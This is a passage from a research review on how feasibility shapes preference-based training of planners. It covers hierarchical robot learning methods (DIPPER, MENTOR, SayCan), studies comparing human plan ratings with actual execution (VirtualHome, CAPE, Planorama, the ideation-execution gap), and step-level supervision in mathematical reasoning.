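$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,g_t) - \lambda\,D(s_t,g_t)\Bigr]$$

plus a bonus for varying its choices. Here *r* is the reward implied by the preferences, and *λ* sets how much the shortfall counts.

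DIPPER doesn't fit a separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy's probabilities until they account for the preferences themselves. If run 1 is the preferred run of a pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t u(s^1_t,g^1_t) - \sum_t u(s^2_t,g^2_t)\Bigr), \qquad u(s,g) = \beta\log\pi_H(g\mid s) + \lambda\,D(s,g)$$

where σ is the logistic function, π_H is the upper policy and *β* is the weight of the bonus for variety. When a preferred subgoal has a large shortfall, the second part of *u* already accounts for some of the preference, so training raises that subgoal's probability by less. For a single choice of subgoal, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to

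$$\exp\left(\frac{r(g) - \lambda D(g)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the exponential formula for training on approval again, with 1/*β* as the strength of optimisation and a deduction for the shortfall.

The penalty measures how far the current lower policy falls short of the best one, which isn't quite the same as infeasibility. If no lower policy could reach a subgoal, such as a point inside a wall, the current policy does as well as the best one and the penalty is about zero. The penalty is largest for subgoals that the arm can't reach yet but could learn to reach. In practice, DIPPER replaces the best policy's value, *V*ᴸ\*, with the lower level's value estimate after some extra training updates, so the penalty mostly reflects how much those updates change the estimate.

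A script generated all the preferences, about 10,000 comparisons for each task. For each run, it counted how often the arm was close to the final goal at the end of a subgoal period, then marked the run with the higher count as preferred. These labels are therefore execution-grounded, and the experiments don't show how well DIPPER would work with people who approve subgoals without seeing them carried out.

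Singh and colleagues argue that the labels solve the moving-target problem because they depend on the states reached and not on the lower policy. A label stays the same once the script has assigned it, but the lower policy at the time produced those states, so a run with a good subgoal can lose the comparison because the arm was still clumsy. DIPPER keeps collecting new runs, which should reduce the influence of old ones.

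Human feedback may also change over time. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that the way COACH interprets feedback fits people's tendency to praise an action less as the agent improves. A person who compares whole runs could shift in the same way.

Singh and colleagues tested DIPPER on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. In the first, a robot arm moves through randomly generated mazes of four rooms. In the second it pushes a block, and in the third it picks a block up and places it. In the fourth, a kitchen robot opens a microwave and then turns a gas knob. The robot earns a reward only when it reaches the final goal. On every task except the maze, all the methods could also learn from one human demonstration.

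DIPPER beat every baseline on the three harder tasks, by up to 40 percent. The baselines included HAC, ordinary hierarchical reinforcement learning, single-level methods, and the same group's earlier method, PIPER, which trains a reward model first. In the maze, HAC and two other hierarchical methods did better than DIPPER. Removing the feasibility penalty made DIPPER perform worse, so the penalty helped even though the preferences already reflected what the arm had done.

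Singh and colleagues also measured how far the arm ended up from each subgoal and the lower level's predicted reward for it. DIPPER did well on both measures, but so would an upper policy that always set the arm's current position as the subgoal. When they set *λ* too high, the upper policy behaved much like this, repeatedly producing trivial subgoals and never reaching the final goal.

### MENTOR: preferences for direction, a limit for distance

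The raters in *MENTOR* are closer to people who approve plans without seeing them carried out. An annotator sees two situations, each with a proposed subgoal, and picks the better one, and a reward model learns from these choices. *MENTOR* warns that people may favour subgoals close to the final goal, which the lower policy can't reach early in training. An upper policy that followed only these preferences would soon set the final goal as the subgoal, so splitting the task would no longer help.

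MENTOR deals with this by limiting the distance to each subgoal. The upper policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i \Bigl[r_{\text{hf}}(s_i,g_i) - \alpha\,\max\{d(s_i,g_i) - k,\,0\}\Bigr]$$

where *r*_hf is the score learned from preferences, *d* is the distance to the subgoal and *k* is the permitted distance. Subgoals within the limit carry no penalty, so preferences alone decide between them. The weight *α* rises when the upper policy breaks the limit and falls when it keeps to it.

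MENTOR regularly tests the lower policy on subgoals that the upper policy proposes, and raises the limit *k* if the success rate is high enough or lowers it if the rate is too low. It also learns the distance *d*, an estimate of how many steps the lower policy needs. One test used four rooms, with the start at the bottom right, the goal at the top right and a route through the two rooms on the left. The goal looks close in a straight line. Without the limit, the upper policy soon proposed subgoals near the goal that the lower policy couldn't reach. With it, the subgoals moved from room to room along the route.

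In the ablation on simulated pushing and pick-and-place tasks, removing the preferences or the distance limit made learning slower and less stable and lowered the success rate. In a separate test of how many preference labels were needed, training took about 3,500 episodes on average to reach full success with no labels, and about 1,800 episodes with ten labels every 100 episodes, or roughly 180 labels in total.

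Preferences were less useful in HhP, an older method with no such limit. On the pushing task, HhP did worse than a standard method that used no human guidance. HhP also differs from MENTOR in other ways, so the missing limit may not fully explain its worse results.

Most of the labels in these experiments came from a script. In five of the six environments, it chose the subgoal closer to the final goal in a straight line, whether or not the arm could reach it. These labels are a pure case of feasibility-blind approval, yet MENTOR still learned well from them. People labelled subgoals in two environments and disagreed with the script on 10 to 20 percent of pairs. MENTOR learned about as fast from their labels, but there was only one training run per environment.

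### Which level made the mistake?

MENTOR's limit keeps the upper policy from setting subgoals that are too hard for the lower level, but when a run fails, it can still be unclear which level should change. To find out, the expert in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) checks the subgoals first.

The expert first checks whether the whole task succeeded and, if it did, gives no further feedback. If it failed, the expert writes down the right subgoal for each point where the agent chose one. The expert then goes through the run in order and stops at the first wrong subgoal, because everything after it happened in a situation that the agent should have avoided. If the lower policy misses a subgoal that the agent chose correctly, the expert demonstrates the right actions for that stretch.

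If a cleaning robot should fetch a cloth from a drawer but heads for the window, the expert corrects the subgoal and ignores how the arm moved. If the robot heads for the drawer but fumbles the handle, the expert confirms the subgoal and corrects the movements.

This also saves work. Suppose a run has ten subgoals with ten actions each, and labelling or checking any one item takes one unit of effort. Labelling every action takes 100 units. Under Le and colleagues' scheme, the expert labels ten subgoals, checks up to ten attempts and labels the ten actions of one failed attempt, which takes at most 30 units. They tested the scheme in mazes of 16 rooms with lava to avoid. The agent's success rate approached 100 percent in fewer than 1,000 episodes, and it needed most of its action labels early on.

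In a second version, the expert labels only subgoals and the lower policies learn by trial and error. Le and colleagues tested this version on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must fetch a key and open a door. They split the task into four subgoals, which together take more than 200 actions. The agent learned the first three quickly, but the last, opening the door, was harder and results varied between runs. A hierarchical learner without an expert largely failed to learn even the second subgoal. Le and colleagues think that learner's bad choices filled the lower policies' memory with useless experience.

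The expert in this version only needs to know what should happen next, not how to play the game. This suits planners, because people often know the right next step without knowing how a robot should move. The scheme works because the lower policies keep learning. Le and colleagues' analysis assumes that the agent can learn the expert's low-level skills, so a subgoal that is right for the expert eventually becomes right for the agent.

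With a frozen executor, the same scheme would attribute failures to the wrong level. The expert would keep confirming that the robot should go to the drawer and keep correcting movements that the arm can't change, so the planner would get no feedback that favors choosing the sponge. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues mention having people compare the outcomes of subgoals instead of naming the correct one, which would let the arm's limits affect the feedback.

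### SayCan: multiplying by the chance of success

SayCan, from 2022, has a frozen set of skills and never trains its planner. Its product of language score and estimated success lets feasibility affect each choice directly. Suppose someone has spilled juice and the robot can't see a sponge. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Language score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
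|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

If the robot followed the language model alone, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there, but using the product makes it look for one first. Once the sponge is in view, the estimate for picking it up might rise to 0.80. The product would then be 0.48, which would probably make picking up the sponge the next step.

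Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in a real kitchen. The plans and the robot's attempts to carry them out received separate ratings.

| | Plans judged correct | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |

Moving to the real kitchen lowered the plan ratings by only 3 points but lowered the share of completed requests by 14. A planner trained on the plan ratings would have received almost the same feedback in both kitchens. The gap between plan ratings and completion was widest for requests that named the object and destination. In the real kitchen, raters accepted 93 percent of the plans for those requests, and the robot completed 47 percent.

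The feasibility estimate improved the plans. Without it, only 67 percent of plans in the mock kitchen were correct. It helped most with 11 requests that depended on the robot's current situation, such as what it was already holding. For these requests, 64 percent of plans were correct with the estimate and 18 percent without it.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 35 percent of SayCan's errors to the feasibility estimates and the rest to the language model. The way they built the estimates suggests why some were wrong. The estimate for picking things up came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, but a different policy, which was trained on human demonstrations and succeeded more often, moved the actual arm. For putting things down, they assumed that the robot would always succeed.

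The engineers also had to turn the raw estimates into probabilities by hand. For picking things up they used

$$\frac{\text{raw estimate} - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2}$$

and cut the result off at 0 and 1. In the example above, a raw estimate of 0.23 gives the 0.10 in the table. If poor lighting pushed the raw estimate up to 0.35, the result would be 0.50 and the product 0.30, so the robot would reach for the missing sponge. Had the engineers chosen 0.25 instead of 0.2 as the lower cut-off, the same reading would give a product of 0.24 and the robot would look for the sponge first. A small calibration choice can decide which plan wins.

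Ahn and colleagues say that SayCan also can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high estimated chance of success. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, added reports of success or failure to the language model's input.

### Robot planners in 2026

Recent robot planners rely more on such reports than on a separate number for each skill. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) use a language model that calls one robot skill at a time, reads a short text about the result and decides what to do next. The text may describe an impossible grasp or a position the arm can't reach. They warn that without this feedback the model may "confabulate plausible but incorrect causes" for a failure.

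Some knowledge of what is feasible is still available before the robot acts, because people write it into the prompt. The prompt describes the robot's single arm and its reach, explains how different objects limit what it can do, and lists its earlier mistakes. When Lima and colleagues moved the system from an indoor robot to an agricultural one, they mainly had to rewrite these descriptions and connect the new robot's skills. They found the approach flexible but fragile. The planner sometimes ignored instructions or acted inefficiently, and it was very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. These proof-of-concept trials don't show how often written descriptions of a robot's limits prevent a bad plan.

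Planners can also learn an executor's limits from results. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a planner learned first from successful runs and then from its own results with a frozen executor. Its success rate on simulated manipulation tasks rose from 18.1 to 71.0 percent. The planner has no separate feasibility score that engineers could inspect or correct.

### When caution prevents learning

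A feasibility estimate that is too low can stay wrong much longer than one that is too high. When the estimate is too low, the planner avoids the subgoal, so nobody finds out that the executor could have reached it. An overestimate leads the planner to try the subgoal, and the executor's failure provides data to correct the estimate.

MENTOR's distance estimate could go wrong in this way. When the lower policy fails to reach a subgoal, training pushes the estimated distance towards its maximum. *MENTOR* reasonably explains that hard subgoals would otherwise look easy. But if the upper policy then avoids that subgoal, the estimate has little chance to improve. MENTOR reduces the risk by training the estimate on recent runs, raising *k* as the lower policy gets better, and rewarding the upper policy for varying its choices. Without this reward, the upper policy sometimes got stuck on old subgoals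 even after *k* had increased. *MENTOR* also notes that too heavy a penalty can make training miss the best solution.

The earlier cleaning example illustrates how much an owner can lose through such caution. The sponge plan is worth 7.2 per job, and the cloth plan is worth 10 if it succeeds. Suppose the robot currently opens the drawer well enough to complete the cloth plan only 30 percent of the time, and that 50 jobs of practice would raise this to 95 percent, with an average of 60 percent along the way. During practice, the cloth plan yields an average of 6 per job, which is 1.2 less than the sponge plan, so the owner loses 60 in total. Afterwards it yields 9.5, which is 2.3 more than the sponge plan, so the owner recovers the loss after about 26 further jobs.

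A planner that multiplies by the robot's current 30 percent success rate will always choose the sponge, so the robot will never start practising with the cloth. A blind rater who keeps approving the cloth plan would accidentally give the robot the practice it needs. But if the executor is frozen, practice won't improve it, and each attempt at the cloth plan will yield an average of 3 instead of the sponge plan's 7.2.

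## Plans rated first and run afterwards

Scripts supplied most of the ratings in the robot experiments. Other researchers have asked people to judge plans written in ordinary language, then tested the same plans to see whether the judgements were right. One study checked household plans against a simulator's rules, another had a language-model agent carry out plans for answering questions, and a third had human researchers spend months carrying out research ideas.

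### Household plans in a simulator

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had language models write plans for 88 household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk. Ten annotators then judged, yes or no, whether the steps would complete the task, and they judged human-written plans the same way.

Huang and colleagues tested the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions. A plan counted as executable if the simulator recognised every action and object in it and no step broke a common-sense rule, for example by taking milk from a closed fridge.

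| Who wrote the plans | Annotators said yes | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 77.9% | 7.8% |
| People | 70.1% | 100% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 64.9% | 18.1% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 39.4% |

Annotators accepted GPT-3's plans more often than plans written by people, although only about 8 percent of GPT-3's plans could run. If a plan has to run to be useful, at most that 8 percent were useful.

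Much of that gap comes from wording. GPT-3 wrote ordinary sentences, but the simulator accepts only set phrases. It has an action for switching on a TV but can't interpret "open TV" or "microwave the chocolate milk". A language-model executor could probably interpret both. Passing the test doesn't mean a robot would succeed, either, because Huang and colleagues assume a low-level controller that can carry out permitted steps such as grabbing a cup. Under that assumption, the plan to fetch a clean cloth works every time, provided it says to open the drawer first. Executability here measures whether a plan is possible with the available actions, not how often a learned executor would succeed.

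The comparison between GPT-3 and people is also uneven. People wrote their plans in a graphical interface that offered only the simulator's actions, so their plans always ran but had to leave out anything the simulator lacked. GPT-3 had no such limit, so its eight-point lead may show only that annotators prefer plans written without constraints. That would still be a problem for training, because the ratings would reward a planner for ignoring what its executor can do.

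Huang and colleagues also tried to make GPT-3's plans executable. After GPT-3 proposed a step, a second language model replaced it with the closest match in meaning among 47,522 permitted actions, and GPT-3 continued from there. Executability rose to 73.1 percent, but the share of annotators' answers that were yes fell to 66.1 percent. Some replacements lost part of the meaning, since no single action covers "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste". Other plans stopped early because no permitted action was similar enough. The standard errors on the approval figures are six to eight points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

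Annotators also sometimes wrongly approved short plans, such as GPT-2's single step "go to bed" for the task "go to sleep". Huang and colleagues suggest that people overlook missing common-sense actions when they judge a plan. A person carrying out the plan would fill in these actions without noticing, but the simulator can't.

### Cutting the plan off where it fails

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) used the same simulator but showed annotators each plan only up to the step where it stopped being executable. Five annotators judged each plan. If a plan for making coffee fails at a closed cupboard, for instance, they read only that the agent walked into the kitchen, and they judge whether that amounts to making coffee.

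Under this procedure, which cuts each plan off where the simulator would have stopped, annotators judged 38.2 percent of plans from Huang and colleagues' translation method correct, compared with 66.1 percent in the original study. The tasks, annotators and language models also differed, so the truncation may not explain the whole drop. Annotators still judge text, but the truncation makes their ratings depend partly on how far the plan would run in the simulator.

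CAPE is also a method for repairing plans. When a step breaks a rule of the environment, the system tells the planner what went wrong and asks for a corrective step. With CAPE's best version, 96.3 percent of plans were executable, and annotators judged 49.6 percent correct. A version of SayCan with perfect knowledge of which actions the simulator allowed produced only executable plans, but annotators judged just 28.9 percent of them correct. Raman and colleagues explain that restricting the planner to currently possible actions can leave it stuck, because it may rate the action that would unblock the task as too unlikely to choose.

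Even with truncated plans, annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was between 0.33 and 0.51 in the simulator. Raman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real four-legged robot with one arm, where kappa was only 0.12 for the version that scored best. They also assume that every skill works perfectly once its conditions are met, so an annotator could learn from a truncated plan that the drawer was closed, but not that the gripper was too weak to open it.

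### Planorama: the same plans for people and an agent

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a planner with a separate learned executor. In Planorama, an interface built for the study, 126 users answered 300 questions, half school mathematics and half trivia, with the help of written plans. For each question, a language model wrote two plans, typically about three steps long, that differed in detail, length or strategy.

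Users first picked which of two plans they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. They then received one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and followed it one step at a time with a calculator or a web search. Balepur and colleagues collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts. They also had an agent built on GPT-4o follow the same 600 plans with similar tools, so each pair of plans has both a human preference and a result from the agent.

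To decide which plan in a pair was more helpful, they had to allow for differences in skill. No user could try both plans for a question, because after the first attempt they would know the answer. If the stronger users happened to get plan A, a simple average would make A look better than it was. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, which educational testers use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. Each combination of a question and a plan has a difficulty *β*, and each user has a skill *θ*. Leaving out some rescaling, the probability of a correct first answer is

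$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\bigl(\gamma\,(\theta - \beta)\bigr)$$

where σ is the logistic function and *γ* measures how strongly the result depends on skill. With *γ* = 1, a user of skill 0.5 succeeds 73 percent of the time at difficulty −0.5 and 50 percent of the time at difficulty 0.5. The model also expects correct answers to take longer when difficulty is higher. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful. The same calculation gives a separate score for the agent, based on its own accuracy and speed.

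The table shows how often each kind of rating picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Who or what picked the plan | Better for the agent: maths | Better for the agent: trivia | Better for users: maths | Better for users: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 55.3% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a model judge | 52.7% | 54.3% | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 38.7–43.3% | 34.7–42.7% | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

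With 150 questions in each subject, chance could move these percentages by about eight points in either direction. The users' preferences are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, but the data would also fit a modest ability to pick the plan that works better for the agent.

The reward models did worse than guessing when the agent was the executor, and nine of their twelve results fell outside the range expected from chance. A developer choosing between two trivia plans for this agent would have done better to run the one the reward models rejected. However, the six models agreed with each other on 73 to 91 percent of questions, probably because their training data was similar, so their results are not independent evidence.

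The plan that helped users more was also the better one for the agent on 57.3 percent of maths questions and 62.7 percent of trivia questions. Some of the disagreements between users and the agent must be noise, since each plan had only eight or nine human attempts on average, and when the agent succeeds with both plans, a difference of a few seconds can decide which one counts as better. Random errors like these pull agreement towards 50 percent, so they may hide some real skill in the users' preferences, but they can't explain why the reward models fell below 50 percent.

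People were no better at choosing for themselves. Balepur and colleagues assigned plans at random, so they could compare users who received the plan they had picked with users who received the other one. Accuracy and speed were about the same in both groups. Differences in individual taste therefore don't explain why the majority's preferences were a poor guide.

### What the preferences responded to

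Balepur and colleagues tested whether simple features of the text could predict which plan people or models would prefer. The features were the number of steps, the words per step, the overlap with the question's wording, the variety of vocabulary and a readability score. These explained 12 to 14 percent of the variation in users' preferences. They explained 37 percent of the variation in the combined preferences of the reward models and the GPT-4o judge in maths, and 58 percent in trivia. They explained at most 5 percent of the variation in how much a plan helped anyone.

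Users tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. In trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and the models favoured such plans in both trivia and maths. In maths, both users and models favoured plans with little variety in their wording, perhaps because "calculate *x*, calculate *y*" looks orderly.

Plan length may partly explain why the reward models did poorly in trivia. They rated trivia plans higher when the plans had more steps, but extra steps made a plan less helpful to the agent. Because the helpfulness score counts time, and extra steps take time, they may have reduced the agent's accuracy less than the score suggests. In maths, the number of steps had no clear effect on the models' ratings or the agent's results, so the reward models' low scores there need another explanation.

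Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 pairs in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. In one pair, the question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page called "Super Smash". The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who followed it answered correctly. A rater couldn't have predicted this without knowing how the search tool behaves.

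In one maths problem, users had to work out the average number of three-pointers a basketball player made per game. The player scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game. One plan calculates totals for all the games and then divides by 15. The other divides first and works with a single game, which keeps the numbers small. Both give the right answer of three. Most users preferred the first plan, but only 30 percent of those who followed it answered correctly, compared with 100 percent for the second.

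Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by users and the agent to carry out the least helpful plans, and sorted them by cause. Most failures happened at a correct step that the user or agent carried out badly, so a rater who checks only whether the steps are right would miss them. In one case, the plan told the user to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", and the user counted six letters instead of seven. Faulty or ambiguous steps caused fewer failures.

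### How far Planorama's results reach

Planorama's users were choosing a plan for themselves, not for an agent. The GPT-4o judge was also asked about users, so its near-chance score for the agent doesn't show that it misjudged its own abilities. People who knew they were choosing for an agent and had watched it work might have done better than 55 percent.

The choice of questions and plans probably made the ratings look less useful than they often are. Balepur and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o got wrong without a plan, so the executor was weak on these questions. They also checked the plans by hand, which left few bad ones for raters to reject. Planorama therefore mainly tests whether people can choose between two reasonable plans, which is harder than rejecting a poor one.

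GPT-4o is also an old model. A current agent would probably answer most of these questions correctly with either plan, so a wrong preference would do little harm. Wrong preferences could still matter on harder tasks.

Oota and colleagues found a similar gap in a newer study that used a language model as the rater. The model scored household plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the goal and the environment, and the researchers compared these scores with whether the executor succeeded. Across planners and executors, the correlation was between −0.06 and +0.18. Most sets of plans averaged above 2.4, which left little room for the scores to separate good plans from bad.

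Task completion varied more with the executor than with the judge's scores. The judge gave two sets of plans by the language model DeepSeek-V4 the same average score, 2.84, though the plans weren't identical. A generic executor completed 48 percent of tasks with one set, and an executor designed to revise the plan after each step completed 64 percent with the other.

### Research ideas after months of work

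*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) studied plans that take much longer to carry out. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored research ideas about language models, some written by people and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers, randomly assigned each one an idea from a topic that researcher had chosen, and allowed three months to carry it out. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers on their results. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

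| Average score, 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, AI ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, leaving the human ideas slightly ahead. With 43 projects, that final difference was not significant. It becomes significant for most measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent, because they all depend on how that project went. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

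An idea's score before execution was also weakly correlated with its score afterwards in most cases, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

The 43 executors were capable, and all of them finished. Another 23 researchers joined but didn't complete the task, and only one of them stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out. Effectiveness scores fell mostly because the methods worked less well than reviewers had expected, not because executors were unable to do the work. A better executor might not have made the methods work better. Unlike the blind rater in the calculation, real raters can misjudge a plan's worth as well as its feasibility.

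Reviewers' comments suggest how this happened. Before execution, one wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". That reviewer was scoring the idea as if it would work, although they added that it might not. After execution, almost all reviewers considered the actual results. They also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak experimental design, which earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned.

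A few ideas did run into practical limits. One AI idea included having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which an early reviewer singled out for praise. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six ideas, all from the AI system, lost a human evaluation in this way. This is close to feasibility-blind approval, since reviewers gave credit for a step that wasn't practical for the executor. But removing these six ideas didn't change the main result, so such cases explain only a small part of the drop.

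Different people scored the ideas before and after the projects were carried out, and they read different kinds of documents. Reviewers can find more to criticise in a finished paper than in a proposal, but that can't by itself explain why scores fell so much more for AI ideas than for human ones, since both went through the same procedure. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea, but reviewers found both sets of projects equally faithful to the original ideas. All the ideas were about prompting techniques, and the results might differ for research that involves training large models.

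### When a model carries out the research

Models can also carry out research ideas, which lets researchers give the same idea to more than one executor. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code and runs the experiment. The executing model writes ten versions of the code change and gets up to two chances to revise any version that doesn't fit the existing code. The system then runs the first version that fits.

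In one study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote ideas for two research tasks: improving a small model's mathematical reasoning after its initial training, and speeding up a small model's initial training. When Claude carried out its own ideas, 84 percent produced a valid result on the reasoning task and 90 percent on the speed task. When GPT-5 carried out the same ideas, the figures were 42 and 78 percent. A rater who saw only the text would have had to give each idea the same score in both cases.

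Nobody rated these ideas, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters would have put them in the wrong order. That depends on whether GPT-5 failed evenly across the ideas or mostly on the ones raters would have liked best. Si and colleagues report completion rates only for whole sets of ideas. But in a later training run, their planner increasingly proposed ideas that were easy to implement, which suggests that some ideas were harder to implement than others.

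The choice of executor mattered much less in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026), in which Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas for improving or worsening a machine-learning program. For 58 ideas, the two models' results were within a quarter of a standard deviation, including 25 that were identical. Ideas that specified exact settings gave the same result with either model. The large differences came from ideas that left choices open, such as which extra data to use, and from runs that failed with one model, for example because it had set its own time limit and stopped too early. A detailed plan can therefore make the executor matter less, as long as the executor can follow the details.

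Bansal and colleagues also had five models predict the results of 269 other ideas. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82 percent of them, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the actual results. The models saw the current code, its score and the proposed code change, far more than a rater usually sees. The three strongest models were less accurate without the code change.

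Predictions from less information have been less reliable. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 human experts and an AI system judged which of two published research ideas would perform better in tests. The system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of past papers, was right 64.4 percent of the time on ideas about language processing and beat the experts by a large margin. Leading models without that training did no better than guessing on the full set of ideas. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported 61.5 percent accuracy over 18,438 pairs of machine-learning solutions when the model first received a verified analysis of the data. These systems are still often wrong, but they seem to learn something from training on results that the preferences in Planorama did not contain.

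As executors improve, more of the remaining error will come from misjudging which plans are worth running. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them by how much they were worth pursuing. Two strong models then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and 412 produced a result. With so few failures, a rater could almost ignore whether an experiment would run, but choosing well was still difficult. The models' top choices matched the top choice of three model auditors more often than random picks did, but there was no evidence that they did better than taking the experiment each model had written down first. The experiments were limited to 45 minutes on a single graphics processor, so larger projects would probably fail more often.

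### What the three studies can support together

| Study | What raters judged | Executor | Main problem for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Whether the steps would complete a household task | A simulator's rules | GPT-3 and people wrote under different constraints |
| Balepur and colleagues | Which of two plans would help the rater more | A GPT-4o agent, and people | Users chose for themselves, with no agent in mind |
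| Si and colleagues, 2025 | How good a research idea was | Human researchers | Different reviewers read different material before and after |

People's approval predicted results poorly in all three studies, but for different reasons that call for different remedies. A list of permitted actions would have given Huang and colleagues' annotators most of the information they were missing. Planorama's users needed to know where the person or agent following the plan tends to make mistakes, which is feasibility in the strict sense. The reviewers of research ideas needed to know whether the methods worked at all, which they couldn't have learned even from a perfect record of each researcher's abilities.

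Planorama is also the only one of the three that compares two plans for the same job, as preference training does. The other two mainly compare averages for plans from different sources. An average can show that raters overrate one planner, but not how often they would choose the worse of two plans from that planner.

None of the three studies trained a planner on its ratings, and even Planorama's percentages can't show what such training would do, because the effect depends on the covariance between people's approval of a plan and the plan's value when the executor carries it out. Balepur and colleagues have released their data, so someone could probably estimate that covariance for the original plans, but a trained planner's plans would need new runs. *Scientist World* (2026) shows how to test the effect of training. One fixed model implemented ideas from an idea generator before and after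 the generator was trained, so only the generator changed. If the generator had been trained on people's ratings of the ideas, the same design would have measured how that training affected the results.

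## Step-by-step labels in reasoning: a step is good for someone

Researchers developed step-by-step rating, which they call process supervision, mainly in mathematics. The alternative, outcome supervision, checks only the final answer. In the early studies, one model wrote each entire solution, so there was no separate executor.

### What the first labellers judged

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. Annotators read a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, then marked the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one from which nobody could reach the right solution "without undoing that step". Steps before the mark were labelled "correct", and the rest "incorrect".

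Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, and used each to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The solutions chosen by the first model had wrong final answers on 14.1 percent of problems, compared with 14.8 percent for the second. Reasoning differed more between models trained without a reward model. When a model learned only from whether its answers were right, 19.8 percent of its correct answers came with a mistake in the working, compared with 11.4 percent for a model that imitated human solutions. One solution correctly found that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number to get the right total for two days.

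The reward model trained on final answers agreed with people's step labels 85 percent of the time, more often than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions, and found a clear advantage for step labels. On 234 recent exam and competition questions, the reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, against 63.8 percent for the one trained on outcomes. The two had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels did better at every amount of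 data. The study did not go on to train the model that wrote the solutions.

Neither study's labels needed to account for who would continue from a given step, because a line of algebra that follows from the line above it is correct whoever writes the next one.

### Letting a model finish the solution

Human step labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with automatic labels, defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, it has a model finish the solution from that point several times and checks the answers. The soft label is the fraction of attempts that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any attempt does and 0 otherwise.

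The model that finishes the solution, called the completer, is something like an executor. It doesn't have to be the model that wrote the step. In the paper's main experiments, one 7-billion-parameter model finished solutions that other models had started.

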